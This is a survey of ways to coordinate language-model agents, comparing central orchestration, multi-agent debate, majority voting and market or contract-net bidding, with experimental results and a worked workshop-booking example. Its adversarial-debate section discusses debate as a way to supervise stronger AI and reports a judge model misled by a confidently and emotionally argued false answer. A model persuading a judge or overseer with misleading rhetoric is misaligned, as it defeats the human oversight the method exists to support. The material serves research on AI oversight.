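# Debate, Market Negotiation and Peer-to-Peer Exchange as Ways to Coordinate Language-Model Agents

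## How language-model agents are coordinated

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It reads its situation, takes a step such as sending a message or calling a software tool, reads the result, and repeats until it reaches its goal or a stopping condition. When several agents share a task, coordination is how they divide the work, pass information and combine their outputs into one result. Most systems use a central coordinator (many papers say "orchestrator"), an agent or program that splits up the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Three alternatives are debate, in which agents criticise one another's answers; market-based coordination, in which they bid and bargain; and peer-to-peer exchange, in which they communicate as equals.

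### Why several agents share a task

The loop separates an agent from a chatbot. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post by the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent filing receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, pulls out the amount and submits the expense. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may stop to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy before trying again. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, its instructions and guardrails, the tools it can call, and the files and systems it can reach, so two agents that run on the same model can behave quite differently.

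Definitions of "agent" still vary. Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, collected 211 definitions from Twitter users and settled on a model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, uses a looser definition that includes any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools, so three prompts to one model make three agents.

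A single agent is often enough, and Anthropic's developer guide *Building multi-agent systems* recommends starting with one and adding others only for a definite reason. One such reason is to keep irrelevant material out of an agent's context, the text a model has in front of it when it responds. A support agent that looks up a customer's order history fills its context with thousands of words about irrelevant purchases, and may then diagnose the technical fault less well. A second agent can read the history and pass back one line. Agents can also search different sources in parallel, and an agent with a few tools for one domain tends to choose among them better than an agent with dozens. However, every handoff between agents takes extra text and can lose detail. Anthropic therefore recommends dividing work by the context each part needs. For example, the agent that writes a software feature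 should also write its tests, because its context already includes the reasons the code was written that way.

Ownership is another reason to use several agents, separate from efficiency. An agent acts on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation whose instructions and interests it serves. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent have different principals, and each principal will be reluctant to share private information with a single agent working for both. Even with one principal, the useful agents may come from different companies.

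Suppose an organiser wants to hold a workshop for twenty people on 4 June, with 12,000 euros to spend. One vendor's agent books rooms, another's arranges travel and a third's orders catering. All three act for the organiser and draw on the same budget. At some point the date is written as "04/06". The room agent takes the first number as the month and books a room for 6 April.

### What a coordination design has to settle

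*A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Moore, 2025) uses Malone and Crowston's classic definition of coordination as managing the interdependencies between activities. Planning the workshop involves several of these interdependencies. For example, a more expensive room leaves less money for flights, and the caterer needs the address and the date. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) divides a coordination design into seven elements, which apply regardless of which models the agents run on.

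| Element | What the designer fixes | Common choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Who takes part, and the form of their inputs and outputs | Named roles, each with an expected format |
| Topology | Who may send messages to whom | All to all; neighbours only; everything through one agent |
| Authority | Who makes each kind of decision | One named agent; a vote or other rule |
| Timing | When agents act | In rounds; on receiving a message; independently |
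| Aggregation | How separate outputs become one | Average; weighted average; selection by one agent |
| Termination | When the work stops | A limit on rounds; answers within a set tolerance; time or budget runs out |
| Failure handling | What follows if an agent is silent, sends garbled output or keeps disagreeing | Retry; use a default; carry on without it; abort |

A diagram of which agents message each other does not show which of them has authority. Three agents that all report to a fourth might be taking orders from it or only using it to record and relay messages. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Orchestration and handoffs* treats ownership of the final answer as the first design choice. A manager agent can keep that ownership and call specialists as tools, or it can hand the conversation to a specialist, which then answers the user directly.

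The right aggregation rule depends on what the agents produce. Averaging suits probability forecasts, since independent errors partly cancel, but not dates. If the proposed dates for a workshop are 6 April and 4 June, their average falls in early May, when nobody wants to hold it. Selecting one of the proposed answers avoids this problem but can pick the wrong one.

Agents also need an explicit rule for when to stop. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide to five common designs, describes a failure in which one agent writes a finding, a second writes a follow-up, and the first responds to the follow-up. This loop can continue indefinitely, and every exchange costs money. A time limit would stop it, as would a rule that ends the work after several rounds without a new finding.

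Nechepurenko and Shuvalov find that failure handling is usually implicit and improvised. It mostly covers failures that produce an error. The wrong booking produces none, because the venue accepts it and the room agent returns a confirmation, so no retry rule is triggered. Older distributed computing developed formal ways to specify how programs exchange messages, but Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that language-model agents break some of the assumptions behind them. An agent's output varies from one run to the next, its messages are ordinary sentences with no guaranteed format, and their meaning can drift as agents pass them on. Even a valid message such as "04/06" can be read as either April 6 or June 4.

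### Four styles of coordination

**Central coordination** puts one agent or program in charge. *InconLens* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing inconsistent agent behaviour, says the coordinator breaks the request into intermediate goals, assigns them to specialised workers, monitors progress, and decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop. The simplest coordinators only route each request to the right worker, while more elaborate ones revise their plans as results come in. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, identifies the style by the coordinator's authority over the whole process. There is decent evidence that central coordination is the default, though nobody has done a full count. Based on published case studies from one framework platform, Weber finds that centrally controlled designs dominated in 2025. *InconLens* ranks them among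 the most widely used designs, and Anthropic recommends a lead agent with subagents as the starting point for most uses.

For the workshop, a coordinator might allot 3,000 euros to the room, 6,500 to travel and 2,500 to catering, and send each agent its instructions. Suppose it writes "04/06", meaning 4 June, and the room agent books 6 April. Only the coordinator sees all three confirmations, and it will catch the mistake if it compares their dates but not if it only adds up the costs.

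In **debate**, agents answer the same question, read one another's answers or arguments, and then revise or defend their own, usually for a fixed number of rounds. A vote or a judge may then decide the final answer. Debate requires contact between the agents. Taking the majority of several answers produced without contact is an independent vote (known as self-consistency when one model gives all the answers), and a fair test of debate has to separate the benefit of arguing from the benefit of asking several times. In the workshop example, each of the three agents would draft a plan for the whole workshop before anyone booked anything. The travel agent, whose draft says 4 June, would challenge the room agent's 6 April. The room agent might reread the organiser's request and correct itself, or it might defend its reading well enough to persuade the others.

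**Market-based coordination** uses prices, bids or negotiated contracts to allocate tasks and resources. Its best-known form is the contract net protocol, in which a manager announces a task, collects bids and awards the work. Agents with different principals can also bargain directly, each conceding what matters less to it. In the workshop, an auction for the job of booking the room would be of little use, since only one agent can do it. The 12,000 euros would be better suited to an auction. Each agent could bid for part of the money by stating what it would buy, and a program could fund the most valuable uses. The room agent might bid with a large room at a low price, for 6 April. An auctioneer that compares only price and capacity would rate that bid highly without checking the date. A contract that stated the date unambiguously and specified who pays for cancellation would at least settle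 who bears the loss.

In **peer-to-peer exchange**, no agent is in charge. Agents of equal standing divide the task among themselves and communicate directly or through shared state, such as a file or database that they can all read and change. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for groups of agents, uses a strict version of direct exchange. Each agent messages only its immediate neighbours in each round, so information takes several rounds to cross the network. With shared state, a finding is available to every agent at once, and the others can continue if one stops. For example, the three workshop agents might share a plan in which the room agent enters "room confirmed, 6 April" and the travel agent reads this before buying tickets. If the date is wrong, the travel agent may query it, or it may treat the booking as settled and fly twenty people in for 6 April,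 and the caterer would then use the same date.

### Where the styles overlap

These categories are convenient, but real systems straddle them. In their survey *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms*, Tran, Dao and colleagues (2025) place debate among the decentralised structures, in which agents talk directly to one another. They also describe a version in which two agents argue opposite sides to persuade a third. The debaters can be equals in both cases, but in the second the judge alone decides. Auctions are just as hard to classify, because some are centrally controlled and others are not. Moore treats the contract net as a classic case of centralised control, because the manager announces the task and picks the winner, whereas Weber lists auctions among the ways in which agents coordinate without central control.

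Other designs change their method of coordination partway through. Equals can elect a leader and then follow its plan, and a centrally run project can leave one difficult part to agents that share a file. Anthropic reports that production systems often combine patterns in this way. It also describes a message bus, in which agents publish events and subscribe to the topics that concern them. No agent plans the work, but a router decides where each event goes, and if the router fails, everything halts. Readers therefore learn very little from the label "decentralised" on a published system. To interpret a result, they need to know who could message whom, who made the final decision, and whether that decision depended on instructions, arguments, prices or exchanges between equals.

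### Interoperability, consistency and fault localisation

Raw performance is one basis for comparing the styles. The workshop brings out three more.

Interoperability is the ability of agents built by different parties to work together without custom connections. The room agent must be able to receive the travel agent's message, which is the purpose of shared communication standards, and must also interpret it as intended. Tran and colleagues assume common ground in their formal model, for instance that all agents use English and stay on topic. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) are more wary in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, arguing that natural language gives agents great flexibility but brings back the ambiguity that the formal languages of earlier multi-agent research were meant to remove. A format that fixed the order of year, month and day would have prevented the workshop error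 if all three vendors had adopted it.

Consistency has three senses, and a system can have one without the others.

- *Agreement on an answer.* All agents give the same value. In the consensus task of Grötschla and colleagues, every agent must end on the same choice between 0 and 1, and either will do.
- *Compatible actions.* Agents make different choices that fit together. The same benchmark has a colouring task, in which each agent joins a group and no two neighbours may join the same one, so identical choices would be a failure. The workshop needs this sense for most of its work: one room, twenty journeys and a lunch order that fit one day and one budget.
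- *The same result on a rerun.* The system behaves alike when someone runs it again under identical conditions.

None of these means that the agents are right. In the experiment in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), the agents have no stake in which number the group settles on, so the test measures agreement and not the quality of the value. If all three workshop agents settle on 6 April, they agree, and their bookings may fit together perfectly, but nobody will attend.

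In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) further divide consistency across reruns into reaching the same outcome, taking the same path to it, and using similar amounts of time and money. To measure consistency of outcomes, they run each task several times, take the share of successful runs *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, 0.36 if four in five succeed, and 0 if half succeed. An agent that always misreads "04/06" is perfectly consistent by this measure, and arguably easier to correct than one that misreads it every third time.

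Fault localisation, or failure attribution, means finding the agent and the step that caused a failure. The main evidence is the trace, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and outputs from one run. In the centrally coordinated workshop, the room agent made the wrong booking, but the trace would show that the coordinator had sent it an ambiguous date two steps earlier and later accepted a confirmation with the wrong month. Correcting any one of these steps could have saved the workshop, so people could still disagree about the cause even with a complete record. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that an explicit coordination design helps because investigators can attribute each output to a particular agent acting under a particular delegation. However, this requires someone to have the whole trace. When three vendors each log only their own agent, the organiser may first have to assemble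 it from three partial records.

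## Debate: agents that criticise and revise one another's answers

A language model working alone can confidently state a false claim or skip a step in its reasoning, and asking it to check its own work does not reliably help. When Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had GPT-4 review its own answers to grade-school maths problems, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5%. Supporters of debate therefore have other agents review the answers. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, compare this to solving an exam question by two methods, where matching results raise confidence and differing results show that at least one contains a mistake worth going back to find.

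*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) points out that two designs are called "debate". In convergent debate, agents revise their answers to produce a better joint answer. In adversarial debate, opponents argue for competing answers so that a judge can assess a question it could not settle alone.

### Convergent debate

Most later studies adopt the procedure of Du and colleagues, or something close to it:

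1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. A program copies every agent's answer and reasoning into the other agents' prompts and asks for an updated response.
3. Each agent writes a new answer. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
4. If the agents still disagree, a majority vote usually decides.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, write the update rule as

*yᵢ*(*t*) = *D*(*x*, {*yⱼ*(*t* − 1) for every *j* that agent *i* can see}).

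Here *x* is the question, *yᵢ*(*t*) is agent *i*'s answer in round *t*, and *D* is one call to the language model. The answers each agent sees include its own previous one. Two agents can give different answers even with identical inputs.

Du and colleagues illustrate debate with a problem that asks for the total number of gems in a chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent guesses the number of rubies and gets a total of 225. The second gets 595, which is correct. After reading the second agent's work, the first corrects the rubies to 140 but keeps a wrong formula for the emeralds and gets 560. One round later, it says it agrees with 595. Criticism may have corrected the first agent's errors one at a time, as intended, but the agent's final message does not show whether it found its second mistake or simply deferred.

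With three ChatGPT agents and two rounds of debate, accuracy on arithmetic rose to 81.8%, from 67.0% for one agent and 69.0% for a majority vote among three. On grade-school maths, debate reached 85.0%, compared with 77.0% for one agent and 81.0% for a majority vote. In some cases the group reached the right answer even though every agent began with a wrong one, which a vote on the first answers could not have done. Debate also improved short biographies of computer scientists, because agents tended to disagree about facts they were unsure of and then drop them.

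Du and colleagues found that agents almost always converged, though nothing guaranteed that they would. The agents were rather agreeable, possibly because of training on human feedback. Prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

### Adversarial debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed adversarial debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two agents defend different answers to the same question. They take turns making statements, and each can attack what the other has said. After a fixed number of turns, a judge (a person or a weaker model) reads the exchange and picks a winner, so neither debater has any reason to concede. Irving and his colleagues hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose, since an honest opponent needs to find only one flaw that the judge can check.

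Later tests support this most clearly when the debaters know something the judge does not. According to Qian's review, Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate beat direct question answering when the debaters could read a source article hidden from the judge. Results on other tasks were mixed, and extra turns did not help significantly.

Persuasive rhetoric can also mislead a judge. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) describes an experiment by Agarwal and Khanna in which one agent stated a true answer calmly and another gave a false answer with confidence and emotion. The judge model often chose the false answer, with high confidence.

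### How the cost grows

Research on debate as a way for agents to solve a task together mostly uses the convergent form, in which the number of model calls and messages grows quickly. If *K* agents each answer once per round for *T* rounds, counting the independent first answers as round one, the system makes *KT* model calls. Each round after the first also requires *K*(*K* − 1) messages if every agent reads every other agent's latest answer, for a total of (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1). Over three rounds, three agents need 9 calls and 12 messages, while ten agents need 30 calls and 180 messages.

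Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, an audit of how researchers compare multi-agent systems with single agents, converts this reading into a number of independent answers. For the same number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the user could buy

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

answers from agents that never communicate, where *r* is the response's share of the tokens in one independent answer, prompt included. With five agents, three rounds and *r* = 0.5, that comes to 35 answers, although the debate makes only 15 calls. If agents reread the whole history instead of the latest round, the reading grows with the square of the number of rounds.

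Long transcripts can also make a debate fail without producing an error message. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran more than 5,500 debates and control runs on 23 small open models. For five of the models, the growing transcript filled the space available for text, and the agents returned empty answers that the scoring program marked wrong. In one comparison, debate appeared to trail an independent vote by 1.84 percentage points, but the gap shrank to 0.06 points when the researchers reran the affected cases with more space.

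### The independent vote as a rival

Du and colleagues took their majority vote over three answers, whereas three agents that each answer once and revise twice produce nine. Huang and colleagues repeated the grade-school maths experiment with the same prompt, but used all 1,319 test questions instead of 100 and compared debate and majority voting with the same number of answers.

| Answers generated | Independent vote | Debate |
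|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | not applicable |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

The second round of revision added nothing, while three more independent answers added almost three points. Debate did better than one agent answering once, which scored 76.7%, but worse than the same number of independent answers.

Choi and colleagues extended the comparison to seven benchmarks, with five agents per group. Their vote used only the agents' first answers, so it took less computation than the debate. Voting still averaged 76.9% against 73.8% for two rounds of debate with Qwen2.5-7B, and 72.4% against 69.3% with Llama-3.1-8B. Debate did better on some individual benchmarks, such as commonsense questions, where the Qwen agents scored 85.7% after debating and 83.0% by voting.

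Some of debate's early advantage may have come from the scoring. When Choi and colleagues extracted the final number from each response using the earlier study's rules, debate beat the vote on grade-school maths by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they then told the agents to put their final answers in a fixed format, the vote won by 94.0% to 88.7%.

Majority voting on a yes-or-no question improves accuracy when agents answer independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose five agents each have a 60% chance of being right. The probability that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² ≈ 0.346. Adding the probabilities for exactly four (about 0.259) and all five (0.078) shows that the majority is right about 68% of the time. With nine agents, this rises to 73%. But voting amplifies whichever answer the agents lean towards, so five agents who are each right 40% of the time produce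 a correct majority only 32% of the time.

Shared mistakes usually weaken the effect. Suppose that the five agents answer independently half the time, and the other half they all give the same answer because they read the question the same way. Each agent is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is now right only 64% of the time. Copies of one model are likely to share some mistakes, so treating them as fully independent overstates the benefit of asking several.

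When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without an outright majority. Choi and colleagues prove that a large enough vote will almost certainly pick the right answer if it is each agent's most likely answer, even if each agent gives it less than half the time. The guarantee is weak for small groups. In a simpler version, where *N* agents are each right with probability *p* above one half, the majority is right with probability at least 1 − exp(−2*N*(*p* − ½)²). For five agents who are each right 60% of the time, this lower bound is only about 10%, while the actual probability is 68%.

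### Why discussion may leave beliefs where they started

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for debate's weak results. In their model, an agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The more balls of a colour the urn holds, the more likely the agent is to give that answer. In each round, the agent adds one ball of the matching colour for each answer it sees, including its own.

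Suppose five identical agents all see one another's answers. Each starts with three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. On average, three of the five answers will be right. Adding three right balls and two wrong ones gives six out of ten, which is still 60%. In a single debate, five right answers would raise the belief to 80% and one right answer would lower it to 40%, but these changes average out to zero across many debates.

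A quantity that behaves like this is called a martingale. If *p*(*t*) is an agent's belief in the right answer after round *t*, then

E[*p*(*t*) given everything up to round *t* − 1] = *p*(*t* − 1).

The example also shows how debate can do worse than a vote. After one round all five urns are identical, so an unlucky set of first answers misleads the whole group. A vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time, compared with 66.7% after one round of discussion, even though the average belief has not changed.

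The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it sees, itself included. Identical agents that all see one another meet this condition, but agents connected in a line or a ring may not. A more questionable assumption is that every answer adds one ball, however good or bad the argument behind it. The case for debate is that sound arguments persuade more than unsound ones, which the model does not allow for. The theorem therefore shows what happens if agents respond only to how many agents give each answer, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

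Choi and colleagues checked by tracking the average accuracy of the individual agents, before any vote, over five rounds. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Benchmark | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 54.0% | 48.8% | 48.8% | 49.4% |
| Grade-school maths | 77.4% | 72.7% | 72.4% | 72.9% |
| Professional medicine | 80.2% | 80.2% | 80.3% | 80.2% |
| Formal logic | 49.4% | 44.9% | 42.5% | 40.5% |
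| Sentence completion | 79.0% | 78.8% | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Commonsense questions | 82.3% | 82.8% | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| Choosing the more helpful or less harmful text | 46.1% | 46.0% | 45.5% | 45.6% |

They call these trajectories essentially flat, which is true of four of the seven. In arithmetic, grade-school maths and formal logic, accuracy falls by four to nine points, which is worse than a martingale predicts. The only gain is about one point, on commonsense questions. Llama-3.1-8B improved in arithmetic from 63.4% to 69.8% between the first two rounds, so discussion can help some models on some tasks. But the figures give little support to the idea that sound arguments generally win.

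### Conformity and the loss of correct answers

When average accuracy falls, agents are abandoning more right answers than wrong ones. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple condition for this. Let *a* be the chance that a wrong agent becomes right during a round, *b* the chance that a right agent becomes wrong, and *p* the share of agents who are right at the start. The round changes accuracy by

(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*,

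which is negative whenever *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). Suppose discussion corrects 20% of wrong agents and misleads 10% of right ones. The threshold is then 67%. A group that starts at 50% gains five points, but a group that starts at 80% loses four, because it has more right answers to lose. The calculation assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same however many peers are right, which real agents may not satisfy.

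Wynn and colleagues found that debate often lowered accuracy. They formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared each group's vote before discussion with its vote after two rounds. Accuracy fell in all ten groups on commonsense questions, in seven on MMLU (a broad set of exam questions), and in four on grade-school maths. Some of these changes are within the margin of error, but others are large. For example, a group of three Mistral agents dropped from 33.6% to 24.4% on MMLU. Agents often switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one after reading their peers' reasoning, and tended to agree with flawed arguments instead of challenging them.

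Conformity also hides disagreement that would be useful to a user, since a three-to-two split among five independent agents shows that the answer is doubtful. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi with Llama-3.1-8B, five debating agents ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam set, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Debate also worsened calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The average error was 27 percentage points after debate and 8 without it.

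A correct minority is least likely to prevail when the majority shares a misconception. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) looks at questions that most agents first answered wrongly. On the economics questions in this group, all three debate methods it compares finished below 10% accuracy. A vote on the first answers would also fail here, but debate is supposed to do better than voting by correcting the majority.

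Choi and colleagues tested what would happen if agents could resist bad arguments. In one version, an agent that gave the correct answer kept it for the rest of the debate. This raised accuracy on formal logic after five rounds from 50.0% to 68.3%. In practice, the correct answers aren't known, so they also tried a version in which an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. With two rounds of debate, this raised average accuracy across the seven benchmarks from 73.3% to 76.3%, just short of the 76.9% from a plain vote.

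### Changing who debates, and when

Debate did worse than voting even with teams of different models, in a test by Ferreira and colleagues. Most of the experiments above use copies of one model, but different models should make different mistakes and so be better able to catch one another's. The test used 80 teams of three different models. Each team debated for three rounds, and the control was a vote over nine independent answers from the same three models. Debate scored 1.04 points lower on average (95% interval 0.52 to 1.61) and won only 83 of 320 comparisons.

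Mixing models made debate better at correcting errors. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. Teams of weak and middling models sometimes beat their best member by ten points or more on knowledge questions. In those cases, though, a vote among the same models beat the best member by 16.4 points, compared with 13.5 for debate. Most of the benefit came from having several models and did not require discussion.

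The strength of each member matters too. In the MMLU tests by Wynn and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of a team with one of each model from 57.8% to 63.4%, but lowered that of a team with two Llama agents and one weaker Mistral agent from 51.8% to 43.6%. Giving copies of one model different personas works less well than using models that really differ. Ferreira and colleagues found that assigned personas lowered the accuracy of small models, and that three nearly identical personas lowered it most.

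Another remedy is to limit contact. If five agents sit in a ring and read only their two neighbours' answers, each round delivers 10 messages instead of the 20 in full contact, and a mistake takes longer to reach everyone. Choi and colleagues found that agents in these sparse debates stayed slightly more accurate over successive rounds. After five rounds, the Qwen agents averaged 71.6% in sparse debate, against 70.5% in full contact. After two rounds, the Llama agents scored 69.9% in sparse debate, against 69.3% in full contact. Both sparse-debate scores were still lower than the vote's.

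A method called DOWN starts a debate only when confidence in the initial answer is low. This fits the threshold above, since discussion does least harm where initial accuracy is low, and it saves money on easy questions. However, it is hard to predict which doubtful cases discussion will improve. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) tests a controller that uses only the initial votes, and finds that it can identify cases where debate is safe but not cases where it is useful. Debate beat voting only slightly on average in that study, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

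More elaborate designs do better. The method in *Remember and Reweight* adds a memory of past experience and weights answers by estimated confidence. With all three models tested, three agents debating over three rounds did better on average than a vote over nine independent answers. The two methods made the same number of calls, but the debating agents had more text to read and a memory that the vote lacked.

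### Results for the same amount of computation

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence for debate. It tested many combinations of agents and rounds with Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, and compared methods that used similar amounts of compute. One agent answering once scored 64.3%. Voting among independent answers reached at best 68.7%, with ten answers, and debate reached at best 70.0%, with four agents and two rounds. Mixture-of-agents, a related design in which models repeatedly combine one another's answers and a final model writes the result, reached 71.4%.

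Debate's lead over the vote is 1.3 points, while the margin of error on each score is about 3 points. The comparison also depends on whether it measures running time or tokens. Wunderlich and colleagues estimate running time, and because a model reads text much faster than it writes, the extra reading in a debate counts for less than it would in a token count. Ferreira and colleagues report that agents in their debates wrote about as much as those in the matched votes, but the debates used 3.4 times as many tokens in total. A user who pays per token may therefore reach a different conclusion from one who cares mainly about speed.

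The practical advice for those using debate is to add agents before adding rounds. In the main experiment by Wunderlich and colleagues, accuracy rose up to four agents, then declined, while extra rounds either made no noticeable difference or worsened results. Ferreira and colleagues similarly found that ten mixed teams improved from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange, then stayed flat through the fifth round.

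Other tests from 2026 are less favourable to debate. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares debating agents with agents that correct their own answers in isolation. On a set of hard exam questions, isolated Qwen agents scored 66.7% using about 6,200 tokens, while debating agents scored 60.7% using about 17,400. With the two other models tested, isolated agents also did better and used less than half as many tokens.

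The audit by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi covers nine published studies, including those by Choi and colleagues and by Wunderlich and colleagues. In 74% of the comparisons with repeated sampling or a matched budget, the multi-agent system did no better, and on average it trailed by 4.2 points. Not all of these systems were debates, and six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the figure is a poor guide to how often debate works in general. It does suggest giving little weight to a claimed advantage over one agent answering once.

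### What debate changes now

Newer models may present a different problem, in that debate barely changes their positions. In September 2026, Qian studied committees of two or three members discussing 50 opinion questions on political and social issues, using several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the open models Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Members reported strong agreement in 71–96% of replies when instructed to be friendly and in only 10–19% when instructed to be hostile. Yet at the end of a debate, they still held their initial option in 92–97% of comparisons.

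Open opposition made little difference. When Qian secretly instructed one member to argue against the other's central conclusion, the other changed its option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates. A lively exchange of criticism is therefore poor evidence that the agents have reconsidered. The questions have no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the agents were right to keep their options. It also does not show that current models have stopped conforming on factual questions.

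Members did change their minds when they conceded a point. In one case, a peer explained how people ordinarily read the survey question, a reading the member had not considered. Qian suggests giving agents different information, tools or environments, because agents with the same prompt and similar knowledge rarely have anything new to tell one another.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formal version of this argument. If every agent has the same evidence, discussion cannot add information about the right answer, although it may help the agents use that evidence better. In the workshop example, three agents that have all seen only "04/06" cannot determine through debate which date the organiser meant. If the travel agent has also seen an invitation that says "4 June", it can tell the others the date in one message. Debate could also benefit from an outside check, such as a program that tests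 proposed corrections, or from agents whose errors are less alike.

Separate information helps only if the agents share it and use it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with five Llama-3.1-8B agents choosing among four candidates. All five saw evidence that favoured a decoy, and each also held part of the evidence that favoured the right candidate. After debating, the agents chose correctly 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for an independent vote with similar computation and the 25% expected from guessing. One agent with all the evidence scored 92.5%. Together, the debaters had the same evidence, but every agent mentioned all of its private evidence in only 6% of cases.

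## Auctions and prices: agents that bid for tasks or trade on answers

Debating agents often fail to share what only they know. An agent that bids for a task does not have to describe its tools, strengths and other commitments, because a single number can reflect them all. The argument for market-based coordination is that these bids let a system use knowledge that no planner has. But agents must judge their own costs and abilities, which language models often do badly.

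### Prices and scattered knowledge

The economist Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that an economy depends largely on knowledge of particular circumstances, such as an idle machine or a ship with room in its hold. People on the spot have this knowledge, and much of it is lost when officials turn it into statistics for a central authority. In his example, if a source of tin fails or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises and users everywhere economise. Most of them neither know nor need to know why the price rose.

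Hayek was writing about people. The first well-known bidding scheme for computers, the contract net protocol, borrowed the idea of contracting but not the prices. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed it for networks of computers in which none has enough information to solve the whole problem. Any computer can be a manager, which has a task to give out, or a contractor, which carries one out, and it can be both at once for different tasks. A contract goes through four steps:

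1. **Announcement.** The manager broadcasts a short description of the task, the conditions for bidding, the information a bid must contain and a deadline.
2. **Bid.** Idle computers that meet the conditions rank the announcements they have received and bid on the one that suits them best.
3. **Award.** The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract, before the deadline if a bid is good enough.
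4. **Report.** The contractor does the work and sends back its results. It can also split the task and announce the parts, which makes it a manager in turn.

Smith's example is a network that maps vehicle traffic. The managers can process signals but have no sensors. Each sensor station bids to the nearest manager, to keep communication easy, and states its position and sensor types. The manager then picks a set of stations that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors. A contract requires each side to choose the other by its own criteria.

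The protocol also deals with some failures. If a contractor stops working, its manager can detect this and announce the task again, and no single breakdown can block all negotiation. If nobody bids, the manager can ask the other agents to say at once whether they are busy, ineligible or more interested in other tasks, and then wait or relax its conditions. All this takes messages, and *COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025) lists communication overhead and congestion in large networks among the protocol's known weaknesses. Smith recommends the protocol for problems that, unlike the workshop problem, split into fairly independent parts.

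A bid in Smith's system describes what a computer can do and involves no money. Wellman later used prices in *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* (1993), which treats a planning problem as a small artificial economy. Each resource has its own auction. Agents tell an auction how much they would buy or sell at every possible price, assuming other prices stay fixed. The auction then posts the price at which supply equals demand, which may lead agents to revise their bids in other auctions. The process ends when no agent wants to change a bid.

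In Wellman's test, two shippers each had to move ten units of cargo across a small network, and their routes shared one link that became more expensive as traffic grew. When they split the cost of each link in proportion to use, the total cost was 1,143, compared with a possible minimum of 1,136. Each shipper overused the shared link because it paid only part of the extra cost it caused. Wellman then added carriers that sold transport on each link at the cost of carrying the last unit. Each shipper cut its traffic on the shared link from 2.86 units to about 2.14, and the total cost fell to the minimum. The saving was small, but it came from changing the prices, without any agent planning for the whole network.

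This result depends on conditions that a group of language-model agents may not meet. Each agent must be too small to gain by manipulating prices, and the cost per unit must not fall as volume grows. Wellman's agents could also calculate their costs exactly from a formula, whereas a language model has to estimate a task's cost and its own chance of success.

### When bidding beats fixed assignment

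Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, set out what agents would have to know for a market to be worthwhile. In their model, a principal gains *v* if a task is completed. A cheap agent L costs *c*ₗ per attempt and succeeds with probability *p*ₗ, while a better agent H costs *c*ₕ and succeeds with probability *p*ₕ. Always using one agent yields *vp* − *c* on average, with that agent's own figures. Running both at once yields

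*v*[1 − (1 − *p*ₗ)(1 − *p*ₕ)] − *c*ₗ − *c*ₕ

if their successes are independent.

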